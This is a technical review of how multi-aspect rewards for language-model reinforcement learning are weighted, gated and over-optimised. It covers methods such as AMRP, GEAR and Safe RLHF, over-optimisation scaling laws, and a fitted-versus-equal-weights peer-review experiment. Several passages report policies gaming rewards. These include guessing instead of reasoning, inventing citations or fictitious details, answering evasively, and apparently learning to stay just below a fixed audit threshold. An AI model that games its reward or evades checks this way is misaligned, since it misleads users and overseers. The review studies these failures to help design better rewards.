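Guessing can earn a higher expected reward than a serious attempt. Suppose that accuracy and two other aspects each have a weight of 1, and that any finished answer earns full marks on the other two. A serious attempt at a hard problem finishes within the token limit 60% of the time, and 80% of the finished attempts are correct. Unfinished attempts earn nothing, so the expected reward is 0.6 × (2 + 0.8) = 1.68. A quick guess that is right 10% of the time earns 2.1 on average. The serious attempt earns more only if accuracy has more than about 2.1 times the weight of each of the other aspects.

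Once most answers are guesses, the policy has trouble recovering, because it learns nothing about being right from a group with no correct answer. If accuracy is the same on every problem, 9% of groups of eight contain no correct answer when accuracy is 0.258, and 47% contain none when it is 0.090.

Accuracy and length conflict on problems that need long reasoning, so compensation isn't the only cause of these results. The training algorithm also had a large effect. Average accuracy on three sets of test problems was 55.9% before training. After training with equal weights, it was 37.5% with GRPO, 52.5% with GDPO, which normalises each aspect first, and 54.3% with PPO. GRPO with equal weights raised the accuracy of another model, DeepSeekMath-7B, from 8.5% to 15.9%. Most of these figures come from single runs.

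### Weights that follow the policy's progress

Yuan's team proposed a method called AMRP, which recalculates the weights during training. It tracks each aspect's average score μ, the standard deviation σ of its scores, and the recent change Δ in the average, and combines them into a priority:

U = softplus(k1 (m − μ)) × (1 + λσ/μ) × softplus(−k2 Δ)

Here m is the mean of all the aspects' averages, and k1, k2 and λ are settings. The function softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) is a smooth curve that is near zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. The first factor is large for aspects that lag behind the others, the second for aspects whose scores vary a lot, and the third for aspects that have stopped improving. The method then rescales the priorities so that the weights average 1.

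With the averages at step 40, the published settings and no recent change, the formula gives accuracy a weight of about 2.9 and format and length about 0.06 each. Format and length therefore have almost no effect on the reward until accuracy recovers.

| Qwen3, average of three tests | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
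| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Doubling the relative weight of accuracy recovered less than half of the loss, while AMRP raised accuracy above its starting point. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare AMRP with training on accuracy alone, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from adapting the weights and how much from largely ignoring the other aspects.

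AMRP also helped when a model had to answer questions with citations. For a Llama model, average correctness was 37.4 with equal weights and 65.7 with AMRP, and citation quality rose from 81.0 to 85.4. But AMRP made little difference when the aspects were ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The average rose from 78.9 to 79.5 for one model and from 81.0 to 81.6 for another. Those scores mostly rise together, so a high score on one aspect rarely made up for a low score on another. The aspects in many sets of human ratings may also rise together.

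Huang and colleagues use a simpler rule. They estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how fully the better answers in a group satisfy each criterion, then multiply the criterion's base weight by the square of 1 minus that estimate. If two criteria with base weights of 1 have estimates of 0.9 and 0.4, their new weights are about 0.05 and 1.95 after rescaling to keep the total at 2.

Both methods give more weight to aspects on which the policy scores low. That is sensible if the policy can improve on them, but a score may also be low because the scorer is too strict or because no answer could do well on that aspect. If a developer has fitted the weights to people's judgements, adapting them replaces people's trade-offs with ones that depend on the state of training. Both methods can start from the fitted weights, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

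### Gates on essential aspects

A gate withholds the reward for lesser aspects until the answer does well enough on an essential one. In the GDPO paper, Liu and colleagues recommend gates because a model often maximises a much easier aspect whatever the weights. If t is the required score on the hard aspect, the easy aspect contributes

r_easy if r_hard ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

In the mathematics example, a short, neat and wrong answer would then earn 0 instead of 2. Liu's team also observed that the policy followed the stated weights more closely once a gate stopped the easy aspect from dominating.

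Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a gate that sets the whole reward to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or earns only partial credit on two or more of them. Otherwise, the reward is the usual weighted sum. Their policy, which answers questions about images, did better on average than one trained only on whether the final answer was right (78.2 against 77.4 on one training set). But they also changed how the judge worked and how they normalised the scores, and no experiment isolates the gate's effect. *RUBAS* (2026) describes a narrower gate for training safe agents, in which breaking one strict rule gives a penalty score only to the affected group of criteria.

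Someone has to decide which aspects are essential. This is easy when a task has a correct final answer, but much harder for a peer review, where a developer might hesitate to withhold all reward from an accurate critique because it never mentions the paper's strengths.

Gates also make the reward sparse. If the policy passes a gate 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain no passing answer and provide no training signal, even if some failures were much better than others. When the clinical researchers merged all the criteria for a question into one group, about two thirds of the sampled groups had identical rewards.

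The judge's mistakes also add up across criteria. If a judge is right 90% of the time about each of ten essential criteria, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer passes all ten only 35% of the time.

Strict rules have often done worse than a plain sum. Huang's team compared equal weights with a veto, which is a strict gate, and with a reward based on the lowest-scoring criterion. The table gives averages over six benchmarks:

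| | Equal weights | Veto | Lowest score | Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.5 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 65.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 67.9 |

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, saw the same pattern and suspect that hard gates remove deserved partial credit when the judge is unreliable. ProRubric may avoid this because its judge reads each group as a whole, so separate errors don't multiply.

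Their own method, GEAR, softens the gate. It first maps which criteria depend on which. Credit for using evidence, for example, might depend on getting the facts right. If the judge gives the dependent criterion a score of p and the one it depends on a score of q, the adjusted score is

p × (q + (1 − q) λ)

The setting λ is the share of credit a criterion keeps if its condition fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply without the condition. With p = 0.9, q = 0.3 and a strong dependency, the score falls from 0.9 to about 0.40.

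A Qwen model averaged 66.4 over three benchmarks with the plain sum, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with GEAR. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties. But the map of dependencies has to be good. When Lv and colleagues rewired it at random, the policy did slightly worse than with the plain sum.

A cap works differently from a gate. In MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon compute

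R = min(S, U) × (1 + Q) / 2

where S is the weighted sum, U measures how well the answer supports its claims as a whole, and Q is the lowest of its scores for relevance, coherence and concision. An answer with S = 0.9, U = 0.5 and Q = 0.6 earns 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Meeting more criteria can't raise that until the claims are better supported.

### Transforming the scores before the sum

A gentler option is to keep the sum but make each further point on an aspect worth less than the one before. A saturating transform does this. One example is

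R = log σ(r1 − c1) + log σ(r2 − c2) + ...

where σ is the logistic function and each c is a score that counts as good enough. If σ(r − c) is the probability that an answer is acceptable on one aspect, and the aspects are independent, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that it is acceptable on all of them.

Suppose that answer A is 3 points above the standard on relevance and 1 point below it on correctness, while answer B is 1 point above on relevance and 0.5 above on correctness. A has the higher plain sum, 2 to 1.5, but B has the higher transformed sum, −0.79 to −1.36. For A, a small gain in correctness raises the transformed sum about 15 times as much as the same gain in relevance.

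A transform of this kind can also rank a balanced answer first when no choice of weights on the raw scores would. The three answers in the earlier example scored (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Taking square roots before averaging gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.63, so the balanced answer scores highest.

The transform gives some signal to every answer, so it avoids the sparseness of a gate, but the developer has to choose a standard, c, for each aspect. If c is too low, nearly every answer meets it and the reward stops distinguishing between them. If c is too high, the transform is almost a straight line and easy aspects can again make up for hard ones. The transform also doesn't help with yes-or-no verdicts, because a verdict can take only two values and transforming it is the same as changing its weight. Clipping a judge's raw scores, as Fan and colleagues do, has a similar limit. It stops an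 answer from gaining much by greatly exceeding one criterion, but several easy criteria can still outweigh a hard one.

### Constraints with a learned multiplier

The last approach sets a required level for one aspect and maximises another subject to it. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, does this with separate models for helpfulness and harm. The aim is to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average harm at or below a limit d. In its simplest form, training uses the reward

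R = helpfulness − λ × harm

and adjusts the multiplier λ after each batch:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (average harm − d))

where η sets the speed of the adjustment. With a limit of 0.02 and η = 10, an average harm of 0.08 raises λ by 0.6. Once harm has fallen to 0.01, λ drops by 0.1 per batch. The multiplier is a weight, but the developer chooses the acceptable level of harm and training finds the weight needed to reach it. Unlike AMRP, the method stops pushing on an aspect once it meets the requirement.

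The limit on harm has to be achievable. If the policy can't meet it, the multiplier λ keeps growing until harm dominates the reward and helpfulness hardly counts. λ also adjusts with a delay, so the policy can swing between too cautious and too permissive.

A limit on average harm still lets harmless answers make up for harmful ones. If a harmful answer scores 1, a harmless one scores 0, and the limit is 0.02, a policy can satisfy the limit while giving a harmful answer to every question about overdoses, as long as those questions make up no more than 2% of the prompts and all its other answers are harmless. A developer can set a separate limit for each kind of dangerous request, but only for the kinds they have thought of.

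## Why a reward that predicts ratings well can train a worse model

A reward can rank existing outputs exactly as people do and still train a worse model. Developers test a reward's predictions on a fixed set of rated outputs, but training pushes the model toward whatever outputs get the highest reward. Those outputs need to be good, and they may be unlike anything the raters saw.

An invented example separates prediction from training. Suppose that the quality of an answer depends only on its length, L words:

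quality = L − L²/200

Answer quality rises with length up to 100 words, then falls because padding obscures the point. People have rated answers of 20 to 80 words, and the developer uses the answer's length, L, as the reward.

| Length and reward | Quality |
|---|---|
| 20 (shortest rated answer) | 18 |
| 80 (longest rated answer) | 48 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 150 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 0 |

Among the rated answers, the longer answer in each pair is always better, so the reward ranks every pair correctly and would do the same for new pairs from the same range. Training helps at first, but the reward keeps rising after quality has peaked. A policy that writes 200 words has a quality of 0, while the shortest rated answer has a quality of 18.

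Fitting the weight to the ratings doesn't prevent this. For answers spread evenly between 20 and 80 words, a linear regression of quality on length gives 11 + 0.5L, where L is the number of words, and explains 98% of the variance. At 200 words it predicts a quality of 111. The only sign of the problem is a slight curve in the residuals, which the noise in real ratings would hide.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also use answer length to illustrate the problem. They mention that in other experiments their optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

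*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls a reward misweighted if it contains the right qualities but gets their relative importance wrong. Fitted weights can correct that fault, but not a score that measures the wrong thing or one that tracks quality only over a narrow range, as length does here. This is a good reason to compare fitted and equal weights by training the same model with each, as one peer-review experiment did.

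### Small errors with large effects

A reward's average error can be small while its regret is large. Regret is the gap in quality between the policy that maximises the reward and the best policy available. Suppose that 99.9% of a policy's answers are honest, with a quality of 1, and 0.1% contain an invented citation, with a quality of 0. The reward model correctly gives the honest answers 1 but gives the others 2. Its average error on the policy's answers is 0.002, but the policy that maximises the reward invents a citation every time.

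A KL penalty limits the damage only if it is strong enough. By the formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength β, invented citations would appear in 13% of answers at β = 0.2 and in 96% at β = 0.1.

Real training may never get that far, because the policy rarely samples the overrated answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified policy that reward errors on sufficiently rare outputs make almost no difference over a given period of training. But the probability below which an output counts as rare enough shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

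It also matters which answers the reward model misranks. Suppose one reward model is perfect except that it reverses the order of the best 10% of answers, and another is perfect except that it reverses the worst 10%. Each ranks 99% of random pairs correctly, because it fails only when both answers fall in the reversed tenth. If we sample a large number of answers and keep the one with the highest reward (best-of-n selection), the second model gives us the best answer, but the first gives us the worst answer in the top tenth. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses rewards of this kind. When the errors were among the best answers, results looked acceptable while the policy stayed close to its starting point, but the win rate collapsed as the policy moved away.

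A small error in the reward can also make a policy fail completely at a task with several steps. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the reward gives a little credit for reaching a useful intermediate state. The policy with the highest average reward stays in that state and never reaches the goal.

### Aspects missing from the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that leaving an aspect out of the reward must eventually do harm under certain assumptions:

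- People value several attributes, and more of each is better.
- Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some of them.
- The reward depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.
- The optimiser eventually reaches the highest possible reward, or raises it without limit.

If the optimisation converges, every attribute left out of the reward ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to improve a rewarded attribute and get a higher reward. This holds for any positive weights, so neither fitted nor equal weights avoid the problem.

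An attribute can be at its minimum without causing a disaster. The theorem requires two further conditions for quality to fall below any given level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to become bad enough, and any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states above any given level of utility must be compact.) The second condition typically holds because of diminishing returns, where each further gain on a rewarded attribute is worth less, while the loss it causes in the others stays the same or grows.

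When a reward leaves out one aspect of quality, training typically raises quality at first and then lowers it. Suppose that quality is the sum of correctness, detail and clarity, none of which can go below 0, and that their squares can add up to at most 100. The policy starts with 3 for correctness, 3 for detail and 9.1 for clarity, a total of 15.1. The reward counts only correctness and detail. Training raises them together, and clarity falls because the policy is already at the limit. Quality rises to 17.3, when all three aspects are at 5.8, and then falls to 14.1, when correctness and detail reach 7.1 and clarity reaches 0.

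Language models fit these assumptions only loosely. An untrained policy can often become more correct without becoming less clear, and most training stops well short of the maximum. An aspect the reward omits may also improve along with one it includes. But omissions still cause damage in practice. The clinical policy covered more of its rubric, while the appropriateness of its answers, which the rubric didn't measure, fell by half.

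### Accurate scores that hardly differ

A reward that ranks every answer correctly can still train a model poorly if its scores are nearly the same. Razin, Wang and colleagues study this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) using reward variance, the variance of the reward across the policy's own answers to a prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. When all the likely answers get almost the same reward, their advantages are close to zero, so the policy hardly changes.

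Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward's variance. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The inaccurate reward only has to score one good answer far above all the others.

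To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several rewards and used ArmoRM's scores as the true quality. Five of the rewards were models that had learnt from different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. For another, the researchers compressed the true scores without changing their order. The table includes three of the five learned rewards:

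| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality correlated positively with reward variance (0.83) and negatively with accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers (−0.51). The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The policy improved more slowly when trained on the compressed scores than on much less accurate rewards. For the first couple of passes, training on one learned reward worked better than training on the true scores.

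This advantage is temporary. With longer training on a learned reward, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. The negative correlation for accuracy is also partly due to the design, which deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward with low variance. The training algorithm, RLOO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO does, so it should undo a uniform compression of the scores.

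The choice of aspects also affects the reward's variance. Suppose the reward is the average of two aspect scores, each with a variance of 1. Its variance is 0.9 if the scores have a correlation of 0.8, but only 0.1 if the aspects conflict and the correlation is −0.8.

Some errors in a reward can even help. Suppose that half of a policy's answers are mediocre and get a reward of 0.6, 1% are excellent and get 1, and the rest get 0, for an average of 0.31. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, training raises an answer's logit (its log-probability before normalisation) at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average). The rate is 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145 for mediocre answers and 0.01 × 0.69 ≈ 0.007 for excellent ones, so the logit rises about 20 times as fast for mediocre answers. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy can then stay stuck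 on mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. A reward that wrongly gave mediocre answers 0 would be less accurate but would prevent this.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as a policy is optimised for a higher reward. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. When they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

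With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

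Gao and colleagues think this fall happens mainly because the policy moves away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on, so the relation between reward and quality weakens. Random errors alone wouldn't produce it. If the reward were quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with a quarter of the variance of quality, each extra point of reward would bring an expected 0.8 points of quality, however far the optimisation went.

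Better prediction did help in their experiments. Larger reward models and more training comparisons led to higher gold scores, and there was weak evidence that reward models with equal losses on held-out comparisons were equally robust. But these models all had the same architecture and source of labels, so they probably made similar kinds of errors.

The pattern also appears with newer methods. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and derived a law that includes the amount of preference data, which fitted the results with an R² of 97% to 99%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve, even after correcting for length, in methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

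Rubrics don't prevent over-optimisation either. In an experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained with medical rubrics reached its best gold score, 31.2%, on a different set of medical prompts around step 240. The gold score then fell while the score from the training reward rose to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points by step 600. In science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

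### Over-optimising a combined reward

When a reward combines several aspects, each score may stop tracking quality at a different point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. The reward combined METEOR, the word-overlap formula, with a score for whether a reply had the same intent as the reference reply, such as asking a question. They used an average of other metrics, for the quality and diversity of the wording, as the measure of true quality.

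The researchers first trained policies on METEOR alone and on the intent score alone. In both cases quality rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface that predicts quality from both scores. Its highest point differed from the two separate peaks, and policies trained to reach this joint point did better than those trained to reach the separate peaks. The best level of METEOR therefore depends on the level of the intent score.

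Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift to the correlation between the scores. That is plausible, because if both scores rise with length, training on one also raises the other. But they tested only one pair of scores and didn't vary the correlation, so the experiment doesn't show how the stopping points move as the correlation changes.

The paper's best method sets a target for each score and adjusts that score's weight during training. The weight rises while the score is below the target and falls while it is above. This resembles the learned multiplier in Safe RLHF, except that the weight can become negative, which pushes the score back down. Targets 10% above or below the joint point gave worse results.

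The baseline used fixed weights, with the best settings chosen from ten runs of 128,000 steps. When training lasted three times as long, the policy with fixed weights was less stable than the one with targets. Weights that work well for one length of training may therefore work badly for another. A regression on human ratings can't reveal this, because ratings of existing outputs contain no information about the length of training.

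GPT-2 is a very small model, and the experiment used formulas in place of human judges. Finding the targets also required measuring true quality repeatedly, which for most writing tasks would mean asking people.

### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works. On most of their benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They also had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on other tests, such as mathematics and coding. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices.

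Benchmark scores were much less closely related to the results of training. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models using PPO. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good ones. Some of the top scorers barely helped because they had been trained from a different starting model than the policy or on different prompts. The researchers report the best checkpoint of each run, so their figures leave out any decline late in training.

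Best-of-16 selection chooses only among answers the starting policy already writes, and it stays close to that policy, with a KL divergence of at most 1.8. It therefore resembles the benchmark much more than reinforcement learning does.

Other benchmarks have a similar problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared the rankings of reward models on three benchmarks with the rankings of the policies they trained. For PPO, the highest rank correlation was 0.37, and the other two were 0.03 and 0.14. These values are consistent with ranking just six reward models, which would make them very imprecise.

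Some measures of a reward model may predict the trained policy's quality better than accuracy does. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that explain their verdicts. Their accuracy was only weakly related to the quality of the policies trained with them, but a score that also checks their reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on HelpSteer3. A reward model that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason will probably fail when the policy starts writing new kinds of answers. Shang and colleagues instead adjusted accuracy to give more weight to errors expected to harm training. Their measures usually predicted policy quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

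### Equal accuracy, opposite habits

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, show most clearly that a reward model's accuracy leaves much about the trained model undetermined. They trained two reward models on comparisons from the same pool, one starting from Qwen3 and the other from Llama 3.2. They gave the stronger Qwen model less data so that the two matched at 79.8% accuracy. They then trained small Qwen and Llama policies with each reward model and asked the policies about 300 things that don't exist, such as fictitious studies and laws, as well as ordinary factual questions.

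| Policy | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left ordinary questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reinforcement learning | 83% | 10% |
| Llama, before reinforcement learning | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen, trained with the Qwen reward | 97% | 10% |
| Llama, trained with the Qwen reward | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained with the Llama reward | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, trained with the Llama reward | 30% | 98% |

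The Qwen reward model scored answers that confidently made up details above answers that admitted uncertainty. The Llama reward model came to favour evasive answers, such as advice on how to look something up. Neither reliably scored correct answers above wrong ones. The policies already made up details before this training. The Qwen reward made this more common, while the Llama reward replaced it with evasion.

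Between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward came without a matching gain in the gold score. The gold score levelled off but hardly fell, which the researchers attribute to their KL penalty.

Wang and colleagues also found that a policy exploited a reward model from its own family no more than one from another family. This doesn't contradict Malik's result. Malik and colleagues saw a drop even between models built on the same Llama base but trained differently afterwards, whereas Wang's reward models all learnt from the same pool of answers. Differences in training data may therefore matter more than model family.

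### Stopping earlier

The simplest remedy is to optimise less, either by adding a KL penalty or by ending training early. In Gao's experiments the two had the same effect. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a penalty simply made the policy stop moving sooner. In the length example, stopping at 100 words gives the best quality. But the reward rises as steadily after 100 words as before, so the developer can't tell when to stop without measuring quality directly.

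The distance from the starting policy isn't a reliable sign of whether the model is getting worse either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the KL divergence, which measures that distance, stayed below 0.01. Figures from so few examples are rough, but accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples had also dropped by 43 percentage points by the end of training.

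*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that a KL penalty can also fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A policy can then greatly raise its average reward by producing a few hugely overrated outputs, while the KL divergence stays small and quality doesn't improve.

Early stopping helps only if training improves the model at first, which it doesn't always do. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the exact effect of two faulty rewards in a small model. When the overrated outputs were initially rare, true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 as the optimisation grew stronger. When the most overrated output was already common, true reward fell from the start, so no amount of training improved on the original model.

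### Rating the new outputs

New ratings of the policy's current answers correct the reward where it has become wrong. In the length example, if the developer refits the line to new answers spread evenly around an average of m words, the fitted weight on length is 1 − m/100. This weight is 0.5 for the original answers, 0 when the average reaches 100 words, and −0.5 at 150. Repeated refitting therefore moves the policy back towards the best length, even though each reward is still a straight line.

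Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula for reinforcement learning that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model trained for each, raises the final gold score by β d log k. Each doubling of k adds about 0.69 β d. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Repeated rounds also don't remove the loss from random noise.

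Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the reward can help even if it never covers every attribute. At each update, the designer rewards the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources needed to improve them. Quality then keeps improving, provided that the optimiser wastes no resources and makes only small changes between updates.

A trusted judge can also check a share of the outputs during training. Wang's team replaced the reward with the judge's gold score on randomly chosen answers, and subtracted a penalty if the reward had been far too high. With the same expected penalty, checking 20% of answers with a small penalty gave a win rate about four points higher than checking 2% with a large one, which was barely better than no checks. When the team chose answers by a fixed rule instead of at random, it found preliminary evidence that policies learnt to stay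 just below the rule's threshold.

If raters prefer padded or overconfident answers, collecting new ratings won't correct this bias, because they will have the same preference in every round. Experiments with a gold model don't show this problem because they treat the gold model's score as the true quality.

### Combining several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and use their average or lowest score, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes. This reduces errors that differ between models, such as those caused by quirks in a particular sample of ratings. A policy then gains less from an answer that only one model overrates.

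Averaging reward models doesn't remove the errors they share. If ten models are trained on the length example with answers of 20 to 80 words, they will probably all favour longer answers, and their agreement will make the reward look trustworthy for answers of 200 words. Averaging the two reward models in Wang's experiment might cancel some of their opposite preferences about invention and evasion, but it wouldn't enable either to recognise a correct answer.

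Fitting only a few weights, as Go and colleagues did, reduces overfitting to a particular sample, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the aspect scores either.

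## Fitted and equal weights compared directly

In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) trained two policies from the same seven-billion-parameter language model to write peer reviews of machine-learning papers. They fitted the reward weights for REMOR-H to people's choices between reviews and gave REMOR-U equal weights. They judged REMOR-U's reviews to be better, but most of the difference comes from a single aspect.

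Both rewards add up the same nine scores. Eight come from a classifier that labels each sentence of the review using these categories: criticism; examples; importance and relevance; materials and methods; praise; presentation and reporting; results and discussion; and suggestions and solutions. A sentence can have several labels, and each score is roughly the share of sentences with that label. The ninth score, meant to measure relevance, uses the word-overlap formula METEOR to compare the review with the full text of the paper.

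The training data came from 16,800 reviews of 5,500 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2020. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a reasoning trace for each review. Taechoyotin and Acuna kept the top tenth of the reviews, about 1,700, and trained the model to imitate them. They then trained each policy with GRPO for 864 steps, sampling four reviews per paper.

### How REMOR got its weights

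The votes came from the same group's earlier work on *MAMORX*, a reviewing system in which several AI agents work together. People compared two reviews of the same paper, each written by a human or an AI system, and said which was better overall or called it a tie.

Taechoyotin and Acuna tried six ways of fitting weights to these votes, using 130 samples. They chose the one that best predicted votes held out from the fit, a linear regression that treats a tie as a third outcome and forbids negative weights. They then rescaled the weights to add up to nine, as equal weights do, and added a little smoothing so that no aspect had a weight of exactly zero. The table gives four of the nine weights from each fit:

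| Fit | Criticism | Suggestions | Importance | METEOR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (used for training) | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 8.67 | 0.57 |
| Linear regression, scaled | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 7.42 | 0.47 |
| Constrained optimisation | 1.50 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 3.63 | 0.46 |
| Constrained optimisation with a penalty on large weights | 1.41 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 3.70 | 0.44 |
| Logistic regression, cross-validated | 0.01 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 3.96 | 0.41 |
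| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 1.54 | 0.73 | 2.34 | 0.33 |

The weights used for training put 96% of the total on METEOR. Criticism and five other aspects each got the minimum weight of 0.01. With these weights, going from no critical sentences to only critical ones adds as much reward as raising METEOR by about 0.001.

An F1 of 0.57 is modest, since random guessing would score about 0.33 if the three outcomes were equally common and F1 were averaged over them. The other fits predicted the votes less well, but two of them gave criticism the second-largest weight of the nine. It is unsurprising that the weights varied between fits, because 130 votes for nine weights is about 14 per aspect, slightly below the 15 to 20 at which Dawes expects fitted weights to predict as well as equal ones.

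The F1 scores are also an unreliable basis for choosing between the fits. Rescaling the second fit in the table multiplied all its weights by about 16. This can't change which of two reviews gets the higher reward, yet F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.47. The score must therefore depend heavily on how large a gap in reward counts as a tie. According to the appendix, the constrained fits' weights can't be negative and add up to at most 1, but the unadjusted weights from the penalised version include −0.16 and add up to 2.67.

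None of the weights used for training is negative, so criticism adds almost nothing to the reward but never lowers it, although the abstract says that the fitted reward "penalizes" aspects associated with strong reviews. An ordinary logistic regression gave negative weights to criticism (−0.20) and examples (−0.74). Taechoyotin and Acuna considered negative weights implausible and ruled them out in the fit they used. The adjustment to the logistic weights also shifted them all upwards until the lowest was zero, which changed the weight for criticism from −0.20 to 0.66. Adding the same amount to every weight changes the trade-offs between aspects, unlike multiplying them all by the same number, and F1 fell from 0.43 to 0.33.

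### Each policy wins on its own reward

After training, the researchers scored both policies on the 5,500 ICLR papers, including those used in training. The "Before GRPO" column describes the model after it had learnt to imitate the selected reviews.

| | Human reviews | Before GRPO | Equal-weight policy | Fitted-weight policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | 0.212 | 0.231 | 0.310 | 0.169 |
| Praise | 0.129 | 0.263 | 0.605 | 0.333 |
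| Suggestions | 0.175 | 0.233 | 0.548 | 0.378 |
| Importance | 0.118 | 0.277 | 0.564 | 0.380 |
| METEOR | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.063 |
| Reward with equal weights | 1.654 | 2.349 | 3.884 | 2.614 |
| Reward with fitted weights | 0.285 | 0.276 | 0.470 | 0.670 |

That each policy wins on the reward it trained on shows that GRPO worked, but says nothing about which reviews are better.

Rewards recomputed from the published scores show that the two policies differed greatly in how much of their reward came from METEOR, which measures word overlap. For the fitted-weight policy, METEOR contributes 8.67 × 0.063 = 0.546 to a fitted reward of about 0.67, or 82%. For the equal-weight policy, it contributes 0.034 to an equal-weight reward of 3.884, or about 1%. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of METEOR than to a general test of fitting weights.

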